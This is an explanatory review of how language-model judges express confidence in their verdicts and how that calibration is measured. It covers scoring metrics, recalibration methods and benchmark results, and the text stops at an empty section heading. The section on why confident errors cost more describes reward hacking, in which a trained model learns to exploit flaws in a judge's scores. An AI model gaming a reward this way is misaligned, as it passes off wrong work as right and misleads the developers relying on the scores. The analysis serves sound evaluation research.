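# Calibration of language-model judges' confidence in their own verdicts

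## What a judge's confidence is and how it is read

AI developers often have one language model grade the output of another. A *judge* is a language model prompted or trained to decide whether a response is correct or safe, or which of two responses is better. Its *verdict* is its discrete decision on one item, such as "correct" or "A is better". Most judges can also give a *confidence*, a number from 0 to 1 that users read as the probability that the verdict is right. *Calibration* is how closely a judge's confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a well-calibrated judge is right on 80% of the verdicts it gives with a confidence of 0.8.

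*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) discusses a grade-school problem about how much Tim saves by replacing a $60 cable package with streaming services. Netflix costs him $10 a month. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost $10 each, and he gets 20% off for taking both. A language model answered $42 because it missed the word "each" and priced the pair at 80% of $10. The pair costs $16, so he saves $34. A judge that is given the problem and the proposed solution and asked "Is the answer correct?" should give the verdict "No".

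Zhang and colleagues ran two systems on this solution, which is wrong, and both gave nearly certain verdicts. A conventional reward model, which is a classifier that outputs a score and no text, scored the solution at 0.999. The other system wrote out a check of each step before answering and gave a probability of 0.0015 that the solution was correct.

The second system is a *generative reward model*: a judge whose written verdict, or the probability of its verdict token, serves as a reward in training or as a score for ranking candidate answers. (A token is the unit of text, a word or a piece of one, that a language model produces at each step.)

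### What counts as a right verdict

The judge of Tim's problem sees one response, so this is single-response judging. In pairwise judging, it would see the $42 solution next to a $34 solution and pick the better one. Pairwise formats vary. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) had some judges name the preferred response, others score each response separately, and others choose from a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. The format affects what a confidence can mean. Guessing is right half the time on pairs with exactly one correct response, but in single-response judging, the accuracy of a judge that always answers "correct" equals the share of solutions that are correct.

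How to read a judge's confidence also depends on what the verdict has to match. Arithmetic can settle Tim's problem, but no similar check can settle which of two cover letters is better, so researchers compare such verdicts with the choices of human raters. Radharapu and colleagues trained on both kinds of comparison, with about 12,700 pairs from benchmarks in mathematics, coding and similar subjects and about 10,200 pairs with human preferences. Low confidence on a benchmark pair means there is probably a mistake, whereas on a preference pair it may only reflect disagreement among people. If 60 out of 100 raters prefer letter A, the verdict "A" matches a randomly chosen rater 60% of the time, so 0.6 is the correct confidence even for a flawless judge.

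### Three ways to get a number

*Token-probability confidence* comes from the model's own output distribution. Before each token, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could produce next. Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, take the logits of the two verdict tokens, here A and B, and apply the softmax function to them:

$$p(A)=\frac{e^{\ell_A}}{e^{\ell_A}+e^{\ell_B}},\qquad p(B)=1-p(A),\qquad c=\max\big(p(A),\,p(B)\big)$$

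For Tim's problem, the two tokens would be "Yes" and "No". A gap of 2 between their logits gives a confidence of 0.88, and a gap of 7 gives 0.999. The formula leaves out any probability the model put on other tokens.

A complication arises when the judge reasons before it answers, because the probability of "No" then depends on the reasoning already on the page. A judge that has just written that the bundle costs $16 has little choice left. Zhang and colleagues therefore sample K separate chains of reasoning, $v_1$ to $v_K$, for a problem x and a solution y, and average:

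$$r=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}p(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,v_i)$$

They normally use K = 32. r estimates the probability that the *solution* is correct, which is the quantity needed for ranking. The confidence in the *verdict* is the larger of r and 1 − r, so the score of 0.0015 above is a "No" with confidence 0.9985.

With a single chain of reasoning, this readout takes no more computation than the verdict itself, but it requires access to the model's token probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can read these, as *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) points out, while users of commercial models depend on the vendor. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) queried the models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, and found that 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23%)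 returned token probabilities.

Leading closed models now provide less access to token probabilities than they used to. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini returned them at version 2.5 Pro but stopped at 3.0 Pro, and that Anthropic's Claude has never returned them. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 listed the 20 most likely tokens at each position, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 list five, and only in some configurations. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 returns probabilities only when the user switches reasoning off. According to OpenAI's documentation, reasoning can't be switched off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so if the same condition still applies, neither model returns token probabilities. GPT-6 Sol does allow reasoning to be switched off, but *Jev in Medicine* (2026), a benchmark of medical questions, reports that the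 probabilities it returned in that mode were incomplete.

*Verbalized confidence* needs no special access, since the judge just writes the number down. Hsiao's prompts, for instance, ask for a True or False and a score q from 0 to 100, so that

$$c=\frac{q}{100}$$

Asking the judge to state its confidence adds a few tokens to the same call, or rather more if the prompt also asks it to argue both sides first. The prompt's wording matters because "No, 10" could mean that the judge is barely confident in its "No", or that it gives the solution a 10% chance of being correct, which implies high confidence in the "No". Asking for a separate probability for each option, as *Jev in Medicine* does, avoids this ambiguity.

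*Self-consistency* treats the judge as a panel of voters. The user puts the same question to it N times, with the sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness) above zero, takes the most common verdict $\hat v$, and counts the share of samples that agree:

$$c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[v_i=\hat v]$$

If eight out of ten runs on Tim's problem end in "No", the confidence is 0.8. Tian, Han and colleagues use ten runs at temperature 0.7, and Radharapu and colleagues settled on the same values after trying between 5 and 30 runs. Ten runs on a yes-or-no question can produce only six different confidences, from 0.5 to 1.0, and these are noisy. If 80% of a judge's runs end in "No" in the long run, a set of ten will often contain seven or nine.

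Voting works with any model that allows random sampling, but N votes cost N times as much as one. Some interfaces return several samples per request, which saves resending the prompt. The interface described in Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page returns exactly one, so ten votes take ten requests.

A fourth method, the linear probe, is a small regression model that predicts from the judge's internal activations whether its verdict is right. Running the probe adds almost no computation to a verdict, but training it requires access to the model's weights and a set of verdicts already marked right or wrong.

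### Calibration belongs to a judge and a set of responses

Formally, a judge is calibrated if, for every confidence p that it gives,

$$P(\text{verdict right}\mid \text{confidence}=p)=p$$

The probability on the left is defined over a population of items, which the formula doesn't specify. A single verdict is either right or wrong, so no one can check a confidence of 0.9 against it. The check requires many verdicts given at 0.9, and the share that are correct depends on who wrote the responses being judged.

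Suppose a judge reliably catches arithmetic slips but overlooks misread words, and says "correct" with 0.9 confidence both for sound solutions and for solutions like Tim's $42. If it grades a model that produces nine sound solutions for every misreading, 90% of these "correct" verdicts are right, so they are perfectly calibrated. If the same judge grades a model that produces one sound solution for every misreading, only half of its "correct" verdicts are right, though its confidence is still 0.9.

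A judge's measured calibration depends on the test set, so a calibration figure means little unless the test set is named. Radharapu and colleagues asked a judge built on Llama 8B, a small open-weight model, to state its confidence on two benchmarks. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.038 on RewardBench and 0.188 on JudgeBench. They attribute the difference to judges getting most of RewardBench right, so that habitually claiming high confidence produces little error there.

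### Where the methods came from

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, set the pattern for reading a model's judgement from the probability of a token. They had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gave to "(A)". Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was reasonably well calibrated about its own answers when the prompt included 20 worked examples. Without examples, P(True) was mostly close to 50% and calibration was poor. They also briefly examined models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turns a raw language model into an assistant. These models looked badly calibrated, though a single temperature adjustment largely corrected this on three tests.

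That repair has not settled the matter, because later studies, which *Position* (2026) summarizes, found that modern models are often overconfident and that reinforcement learning can make their calibration worse. P(True) has also done badly at checking verdicts. In *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025) had a 72-billion-parameter mathematics model judge 1,152 solution steps and then assess its own verdicts by a version of P(True) without worked examples. Its scores ranked right verdicts above wrong ones less often than chance would (an AUROC of 0.33, where chance is 0.5). Averaging over sampled chains of reasoning, much as Zhang and colleagues do, reached 0.68. The study covers only one model and 150 problems, but it is a reason not to assume that the 2022 result holds for judges.

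In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked models to state their confidence as a number, because RLHF damages the calibration of a model's own probabilities. On three sets of factual questions, stated confidence often had about half the calibration error of those probabilities. For GPT-3.5 on trivia questions, the error fell from 0.140 to 0.068. Most of the models were closed, so the team estimated their probabilities from ten sampled answers. For those models, stated confidence therefore beat something close to self-consistency, although many people have since cited the result as a win over token probabilities.

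Newer work suggests the ranking is even less stable. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, studied question answering rather than judging. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the prompt under which they measured the token probability. The average token probability rose from 0.149 to 0.732, and in 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, the change reversed which of the two signals was better calibrated. For judges, Hsiao found that on tasks where human raters disagree, token-based scores held up better with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but stated confidence held up better with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. That comparison covers four models from one company, because no other leading vendor still returned token probabilities.

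Zhang and colleagues introduced the use of the probability of "Yes" as a score. They trained verifiers to produce that token after correct solutions and "No" after wrong ones, then had a generator write several solutions to each problem and kept the one with the highest score. On grade-school mathematics, this raised the share of problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. The result shows that the scores rank solutions well, but it does not directly measure calibration, because the method would work just as well if every score were too high by the same amount. On a harder problem, the verifier found the mistake in a solution but still gave it a score of 0.438, which favors "No" only slightly.

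Since then, use of the score has moved from choosing among finished answers to training models. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) uses a verifier's confidence as the reward in reinforcement learning, in domains well beyond mathematics. Many people also now read the probability from judges they have only prompted, often with a required output format. Under those conditions, Qi and colleagues found that nearly all verdict-token probabilities were above 0.999, whether the verdict was right or wrong.

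### Why confident errors cost more than hesitant ones

A wrong verdict at 0.55 confidence does limited damage, because anyone who uses the confidence will treat the verdict with suspicion. The wrong verdict on the $42 solution can do more damage, because a confidence of 0.999 gives users no reason to doubt it.

Suppose a developer filters training data by keeping only solutions that the judge calls correct with confidence of 0.95 or more. The developer expects at most one bad solution in twenty. If only three in four of those verdicts are right, a quarter of the kept data is wrong, and the next model is trained on it. Gaps of that size occur in practice. On JudgeBench, where each pair contains one correct and one subtly wrong response, Tian, Han and colleagues found that GPT-4o was right about half the time, while most of its stated confidences were between 90% and 100%.

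A judge's mistakes do more harm when its confidence is used as a reward, because optimization favors responses that the judge overrates. If a generator writes 64 solutions and the system keeps the one with the highest score, one wrong solution at 0.999 beats 63 correct ones at 0.98. In reinforcement learning, the same wrong solution earns nearly the full reward, and the model becomes more likely to misread "each" again. Ye and colleagues call this reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in the reward model without reasoning any better. Even a judge that is well calibrated on ordinary responses can be vulnerable, because selection picks out the few wrong responses that it scores highest.

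When judges replace human reviewers, the confident verdicts are usually accepted and the rest are sent to a person. No reviewer would see Tim's $42. The problem wouldn't show up in the reviewers' records either, because they cover only the items on which the judge was unsure. Someone also has to check a random sample of the confident verdicts.

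## How calibration is scored and what each score misses

For each verdict in a checked sample, the standard calibration scores need only the confidence $c_i$ that the judge gave and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point this out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026). They also looked through the technical reports of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

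Two invented judges show how the scores differ. Judge 1 gives a confidence of 0.95 on every verdict. It gets 94 of 100 right on an easy set and 65 of 100 on a hard set. Judge 2 also gets 65 right on the hard set, but it gives a confidence of 0.9 on 40 verdicts, of which 36 are right, and 0.5 on the other 60, of which 29 are right. The last row of the table is for a judge that gets the same 65 right and always gives 0.65. Lower is better in every column except AUROC.

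| | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC | Kuiper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1, easy set | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Judge 1, hard set | 0.30 | 0.32 | 1.08 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Judge 2, hard set | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.01 |
| Constant 0.65, hard set | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

### Expected calibration error

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), an evaluator sorts N verdicts into B bins by confidence, usually ten bins of width 0.1. The score is the average gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, weighted by the number of verdicts $n_b$ in the bin:

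$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\big|$$

All of Judge 1's verdicts fall into one bin, so its ECE on the hard set is |0.65 − 0.95| = 0.30. Judge 2's verdicts fall into two bins, so its ECE is 0.4 × |0.90 − 0.90| + 0.6 × |0.483 − 0.50| = 0.01.

Judge 1 also has an ECE of 0.01 on the easy set. It behaves the same way there, but its fixed confidence happens to be close to its 94% accuracy. An easy benchmark therefore hides overconfidence. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) lists this among the limitations of ECE.

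A judge can also get a perfect ECE with confidences that don't distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones. The constant 0.65 in the last row has an ECE of zero, slightly better than Judge 2's, but it doesn't help find the 35 wrong verdicts. Judge 2's confidences are much more useful, because someone who accepts only its verdicts at 0.9 gets 36 right out of 40.

ECE doesn't show the direction of the error either. A judge with a confidence of 0.65 and an accuracy of 95% would score 0.30, the same as Judge 1 on the hard set. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) therefore also reports a signed gap, which is positive for overconfidence:

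$$G=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)$$

The signed gap, G, has the opposite weakness, because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out. If a judge is overconfident by 0.2 on half its verdicts and underconfident by 0.2 on the rest, G is zero while ECE is 0.2.

### Brier score and log loss

The Brier score and log loss compare each confidence directly with its outcome, so they need no bins:

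$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

$$\text{Log loss}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i\ln c_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-c_i)\big]$$

Both are *proper scoring rules*, which means that a judge gets the best expected score by giving the true probability. For a verdict with probability p of being right, the expected Brier score of a judge that gives c is

$$p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2=(c-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

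and this is smallest when c = p. The constant 0.65 therefore no longer beats Judge 2. It scores 0.23 against 0.19, because Judge 2 separates safer verdicts from riskier ones.

When verdicts share a small number of confidence values, the Brier score splits exactly into three parts, with one group b for each value:

$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}(\text{conf}_b-\text{acc}_b)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}(\text{acc}_b-\text{acc})^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\text{acc}(1-\text{acc})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

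Reliability is the calibration error. Resolution measures how far the groups differ in accuracy, and uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy. On the hard set, Judge 1's score is 0.09 − 0 + 0.2275 = 0.32, and Judge 2's is 0.0002 − 0.0417 + 0.2275 = 0.19. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, considers the split less useful for algorithms than for human forecasters, because algorithms rarely output the same probability twice. Judges that state their confidence in words do repeat the same values, so the split suits them well.

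The split also shows why Brier scores from different test sets are hard to compare. Judge 1's score of 0.06 on the easy set is better than Judge 2's 0.19 almost entirely because Judge 1's items were easier, which made the uncertainty term smaller.

Log loss penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. The penalty for a wrong verdict is at most 1 under the Brier score, but under log loss it is 3.0 at a confidence of 0.95, 6.9 at 0.999 and infinite at 1. The heavier penalty fits the harm that confident errors do, but it lets a few items dominate the score, including items that a human labelled wrongly.

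Self-consistency often runs into this problem because ten unanimous votes give a confidence of exactly 1. To get a finite log loss, the evaluator has to cap confidence just below 1, and the choice of cap affects the result. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian and colleagues report a log loss of 0.85 for GPT-4.1's stated confidence and 6.04 for voting. The Brier scores were much closer, at 0.29 for stated confidence and 0.35 for voting.

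### Discrimination

AUROC measures discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks right verdicts above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC}=P(c_{\text{right}}>c_{\text{wrong}})+\tfrac12P(c_{\text{right}}=c_{\text{wrong}})$$

Judge 2 has 65 right verdicts and 35 wrong ones, which makes 2,275 pairs of one right and one wrong verdict. The right verdict has the higher confidence in 1,116 pairs, and 1,043 are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is (1,116 + 521.5) / 2,275 = 0.72. Every pair is a tie for Judge 1, so its AUROC is 0.5 on both sets. Papers often leave the tie term out of the formula. Without it, Judge 1 would score 0 and Judge 2 would score 0.49.

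AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. If Judge 2 gave 0.99 and 0.98 instead of 0.9 and 0.5, its AUROC would still be 0.72, but its ECE would rise from 0.01 to 0.33. A judge can have calibration or discrimination without the other. For filtering or deferral, a user needs discrimination to find the wrong verdicts and calibration to know how many remain above a given threshold.

### Bins and small samples

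ECE depends on where the evaluator puts the bin boundaries. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) had GPT-5.2 answer multiple-choice questions and state its confidence. With the same answers and confidences, its ECE was 0.082 with 10 bins, 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20. For LLaMA-4-Maverick, it rose from 0.115 to 0.145.

A common alternative is equal-mass ECE, also called adaptive calibration error. The evaluator sorts the verdicts by confidence and cuts the list into B bins of equal size, so each gap has the same weight:

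$$\text{ECE}_{\text{EM}}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\big|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\big|$$

Equal-mass bins each hold about the same number of verdicts, so none is nearly empty, and Lane's review cites evidence that they have less bias than equal-width bins. But a bin can cover a wide range of confidences where verdicts are scarce. Dai and Wang measured a calibration error of 0.051 for GPT-5.2 with ten equal-mass bins and 0.082 with ten equal-width bins.

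Tied confidences can distort the equal-mass ECE. Dividing Judge 1's 100 easy verdicts into ten bins of ten splits identical confidences arbitrarily. A bin with no mistakes has an accuracy of 1.0 and a bin with one mistake has 0.9, both 0.05 away from the stated confidence of 0.95. The equal-mass ECE is therefore at least 0.05, five times the equal-width figure.

Small samples raise ECE because chance differences between accuracy and confidence count as error in either direction. If a perfectly calibrated judge gives 100 verdicts with confidences close to 0.8, and they are split into ten equal-mass bins, the expected ECE is about 0.10, entirely from noise. With 1,000 verdicts, it would be about 0.03.

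*The Confidence Trap* (2026), a study of gender bias in language models, measured the effect of sample size on real data by drawing 100 random subsets of each size from a test of 771 items. The average ECE fell from 0.263 with 50 items to 0.240 with 500, and its standard deviation fell from 0.038 to 0.008. The drop in standard deviation is somewhat exaggerated because subsets of 500 from a pool of 771 share most of their items. Still, a difference of 0.03 in ECE between two judges means little if each has only 50 labelled verdicts.

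### The Kuiper statistic

The Kuiper statistic avoids bins by adding up errors along the sorted list. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, order the verdicts from lowest to highest confidence and compute a running total, starting from $C_0=0$:

$$C_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(y_j-c_j),\qquad \text{Kuiper}=\max_{i<k}\,\big|C_k-C_i\big|$$

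The running total falls where the judge is overconfident and rises where it is underconfident. The Kuiper statistic is the distance between the total's highest and lowest points. This distance equals the largest net error over any unbroken stretch of the list, as a share of all verdicts.

Its main advantage is that chance alone has a known effect. For a perfectly calibrated judge with many verdicts, the expected value is about

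$$1.6\times\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i(1-c_i)}$$

For a perfectly calibrated judge, the expected Kuiper statistic over N verdicts is at most 0.8/√N, which is 0.08 for 100 verdicts and 0.04 for 400, and it approaches zero as N grows. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues prove that the expected binned ECE of such a judge stays above a fixed positive number if the bins keep getting narrower while the number of verdicts in each stays limited. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) uses the Kuiper statistic instead of ECE for this reason.

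Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues put tied verdicts in random order, which adds noise. By the formula above, a perfectly calibrated judge with Judge 2's confidences would then score about 0.07 on 100 verdicts. The figures in the table are computed with tied verdicts kept together.

Radharapu and colleagues use the Kuiper statistic as their main measure for judges, but multiply each difference $y_j-c_j$ by the confidence $c_j$ so that errors at high confidence count more. Their values are therefore not comparable with unweighted ones. The choice of score can change the conclusion. For a Llama 8B judge on JudgeBench, voting looked far better calibrated than stated confidence by the weighted Kuiper statistic (0.076 against 0.205), but only slightly better by ECE (0.171 against 0.188). The two scores can disagree in this way when a judge is overconfident in one range and underconfident in another,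 because ECE adds up both errors while the Kuiper statistic reflects the range where the net error is largest.

### When a judge uses only a few confidence values

Stated confidences tend to cluster on a few round numbers. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, to classify 872 movie reviews as positive or negative and to state its confidence from 0 to 100. The model used eight distinct values, and it stated exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. Dai and Wang found the same pattern in six other models, which used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible values. Neither study tested judges, but a judge that states its confidence produces the same kind of output.

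When a judge reports only a few distinct confidence values, users have few thresholds to choose from. With Qwen3-32B, rejecting the least confident 23.6% of the classifications left an accuracy of 97.9% on the rest. The next available threshold rejected 39.7% and left an accuracy of 98.7%, so anyone who wanted 98% had to discard another 16.1% of the data.

Sparsity also distorts a popular score, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC). The curve shows the accuracy of the remaining verdicts as the user rejects more of the least confident ones. By convention, it ends at an accuracy of 1.0 when the user has rejected everything. Between available thresholds, an evaluator can either draw a straight line (linear interpolation) or hold the accuracy flat until the next threshold (stepwise interpolation).

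On the hard set, Judge 1 gives every verdict the same confidence, so it can't reject its mistakes first. Its curve has only two points, 0.65 with nothing rejected and 1.0 with everything rejected. A straight line between them gives an area of 0.825, which is misleadingly close to Judge 2's 0.845. Stepwise interpolation gives 0.65 for Judge 1 and 0.75 for Judge 2.

Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five ways of getting a confidence from Qwen3-32B on four datasets, and the ranking depended on the interpolation:

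| Method | Linear AUARC (rank) | Stepwise AUARC (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency, four samples | 0.808 (1) | 0.683 (5) |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 (2) | 0.713 (4) |
| Stated confidence for the two likeliest answers | 0.757 (3) | 0.731 (2) |
| Average of four stated confidences | 0.741 (4) | 0.734 (1) |
| Token probability | 0.723 (5) | 0.723 (3) |

Without linear interpolation, self-consistency fell from first to last of four methods by AUARC with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Interpolation had raised its score the most because four samples can produce only a handful of confidence values. Token probabilities are nearly continuous, so their score did not change. Merdjanovska and colleagues also found linear interpolation in the public code of several earlier papers, so published AUARC rankings need checking before anyone relies on them.

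Their remedy is to use the probabilities behind the stated number. A model that writes "95" also assigns some probability to other digits, and averaging over the possible digits increases the number of distinct confidence values from 8 to 630. This raised the stepwise AUARC from 0.713 to 0.736 but barely changed ECE, which went from 0.235 to 0.234. The method requires access to token probabilities.

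### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

A developer who finds that a judge is overconfident can fit a recalibration map, a function that turns raw confidence into better calibrated confidence. Two simple maps work on the log-odds of the confidence:

$$\operatorname{logit}(c)=\ln\frac{c}{1-c},\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

For token-probability confidence with two verdict tokens, logit(c) is just the gap between the tokens' logits. *Temperature scaling* divides it by a single number T:

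$$c_T=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{logit}(c)}{T}\right)$$

The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on a set of labelled verdicts. A T above 1 moves confidence toward 0.5, and a T below 1 moves it further away. Sampling temperature uses the same division, but it changes which text the model writes, whereas temperature scaling adjusts the confidence after the verdict is final.

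*Platt scaling* fits a slope a and an offset b:

$$c'=\sigma\big(a\operatorname{logit}(c)+b\big)$$

Temperature scaling is the special case of Platt scaling with a = 1/T and b = 0. The offset b matters when a judge does worse than chance, as some do on hard pairs, because it lets Platt scaling turn a confidence of 0.9 into one below 0.5, which temperature scaling can't do. Both methods require capping stated confidences of 100% at a lower value, because their log-odds are infinite.

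For Judge 1 on the hard set, the best temperature T is about 4.8, which lowers every confidence of 0.95 to 0.65. ECE drops from 0.30 to zero and the Brier score from 0.32 to 0.23, but AUROC stays at 0.5. The same T would leave Judge 1 underconfident by 0.29 on the easy set, so a correction that works on one set of responses can fail on another.

AUROC depends only on how the confidences of right verdicts rank against those of wrong ones. A strictly increasing map f doesn't change it, because f(c₁) > f(c₂) exactly when c₁ > c₂, and ties remain ties. Temperature scaling is strictly increasing, and so is Platt scaling when a is positive. A user who accepts the most confident 40% of verdicts therefore accepts the same ones before and after such recalibration, although their confidence values may be better calibrated. If there were eight distinct confidence values before recalibration, there are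 still eight afterward.

However, a map that replaces every confidence in a bin with the bin's accuracy creates new ties, which can change AUROC. Platt scaling can also change the order of the confidences if the developer applies it to the probability of "Yes" instead of the confidence in the verdict. For example, if one item has a "Yes" probability of 0.7 and another has 0.2, the verdicts are "Yes" with confidence 0.7 and "No" with confidence 0.8. Adding 1 to the log-odds of "Yes" changes these confidences to 0.86 and 0.60, which reverses their order.

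Temperature scaling over a whole vocabulary does not always preserve the order of confidence scores, because the new top probability depends on how the remaining probability was spread over the other tokens. The effect seems small in practice. Radharapu and colleagues compared the AUROC of raw and temperature-scaled token probabilities for seven judges on JudgeBench, and the largest change was 1.4 percentage points.

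### The TH-Score

Tian and colleagues argue that ECE and the Brier score pay too little attention to the most confident verdicts, which matter most when developers filter data. They propose the TH-Score, which covers only verdicts with a confidence within ε of 0 or 1. In their main experiments ε is 0.1, so the score counts confidences above 0.9 or below 0.1:

$$\text{TH}=\big(e^{\,\text{acc}-0.5}-1\big)\times\text{percentage}$$

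Here acc is the accuracy of the verdicts in those two ranges, and the percentage is their share of all verdicts. The score rises when a judge is confident more often and when its confident verdicts are more accurate, which makes it useful for choosing a judge to filter data.

The score is a weak measure of calibration because its formula doesn't compare accuracy with confidence. On the hard set, Judge 1 scores 16.2 although it is overconfident by 0.30. Judge 2 scores zero because its confidence is exactly 0.9, and Tian and colleagues define the range as strictly above 0.9. If the range included 0.9, Judge 2 would score 19.7.

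The formula as written also raises the score for a correct verdict at 3% confidence, even though such a verdict is badly calibrated. In a pairwise test, confidence from voting or from two verdict tokens can't fall below 0.5, so the low range is always empty for those methods.

Rankings also depend on ε. With ε = 0.05, R1-Distill-Llama scored 5.42 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.37, because only 1% of its verdicts fell in the range. With ε = 0.1, GPT-4.1 led by 7.55 to 7.01.

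The published values also need to be read with caution. They are about half of what the formula gives. GPT-4.1 was 83.46% accurate on the 38% of its verdicts in the range, which gives a score of 15.1, but the published score is 7.55. In addition, one of the paper's tables lists 17.52 for Qwen3-235B and 14.59 for DeepSeek-R1, while another swaps the two scores.

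## Tests on answers known to be right or wrong

When an exam key or a program's test suite determines whether a verdict is right, disagreement among raters can't affect the results. But this method covers only a narrow range of subjects, mostly mathematics, coding, logic and exam knowledge.

### Fourteen judges on JudgeBench

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) contains 350 pairs of responses to hard questions that GPT-4o sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Both responses in a pair come from GPT-4o, so a judge can't pick the better one by its style. Of the pairs, 154 test knowledge, 98 reasoning, 56 mathematics and 42 coding.

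This method produces pairs that are especially hard for the model that wrote them to judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 64.3% of the GPT-4o pairs correctly, but only 44.8% of a second set that Tan and colleagues built from Claude's own answers.

Tian and colleagues ran 14 judges on the 350 pairs and measured their confidence in three ways: by a stated number, by the share of ten votes, and, for eight judges, by token probabilities. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE.

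| Judge | Stated confidence | Ten votes | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% / 0.118 | 78.9% / 0.130 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% / 0.121 | 85.4% / 0.072 | 78.3% / 0.068 |
| o3-mini | 74.3% / 0.160 | 76.0% / 0.185 | – |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 65.7% / 0.273 | 67.7% / 0.181 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% / 0.180 | 64.3% / 0.345 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% / 0.264 | 63.1% / 0.349 | 63.4% / 0.345 |
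| R1-Distill-Llama | 59.7% / 0.310 | 71.7% / 0.151 | – |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55.7% / 0.327 | 56.0% / 0.423 | 55.1% / 0.426 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% / 0.393 | 49.7% / 0.471 | 50.9% / 0.451 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49.7% / 0.362 | 50.6% / 0.479 | 48.3% / 0.508 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42.0% / 0.474 | 42.9% / 0.543 | 43.4% / 0.535 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.4% / 0.305 | 52.6% / 0.144 | – |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26.9% / 0.570 | 28.3% / 0.674 | 28.0% / 0.661 |
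| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% / 0.742 | 19.4% / 0.689 | 23.4% / 0.646 |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have superseded all of them.

The more accurate judges have lower expected calibration error (ECE), but most judges seem to state a confidence of around 0.9 however often they are right. The gap between a judge's average confidence and its accuracy can't exceed its ECE, so accuracy plus ECE is an upper limit on average confidence. When judges state their confidence, this limit is between 0.82 and 0.95 for 13 of the 14, while their accuracy ranges from 20% to 77%. Qwen3-235B was nearly four times as accurate as Mistral-Nemo, but its limit is 0.89 and Mistral-Nemo's is 0.95.

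The Brier scores show whether a judge's stated confidence helped distinguish its right verdicts from its wrong ones. GPT-4o scored 0.40, the same as a judge that was right 49.7% of the time and always gave a confidence of 0.89. Its stated confidence was therefore almost useless for finding its mistakes. DeepSeek-R1's confidence did help. It scored 0.13, while a judge with the same accuracy and a constant confidence of 0.89 would have scored 0.19.

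Voting lowered the ECE for five judges and raised it for nine. Four of the five that improved (DeepSeek-R1, the two models distilled from it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash) can reason at length before answering, which probably makes their verdicts vary more between runs. GPT-4.1's accuracy and ECE with voting add up to 0.98, which suggests that nearly all ten votes usually agreed, even though more than a third of its verdicts were wrong. Token probabilities gave a higher ECE than stated confidence for six of the eight judges.

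### Order flips counted as errors

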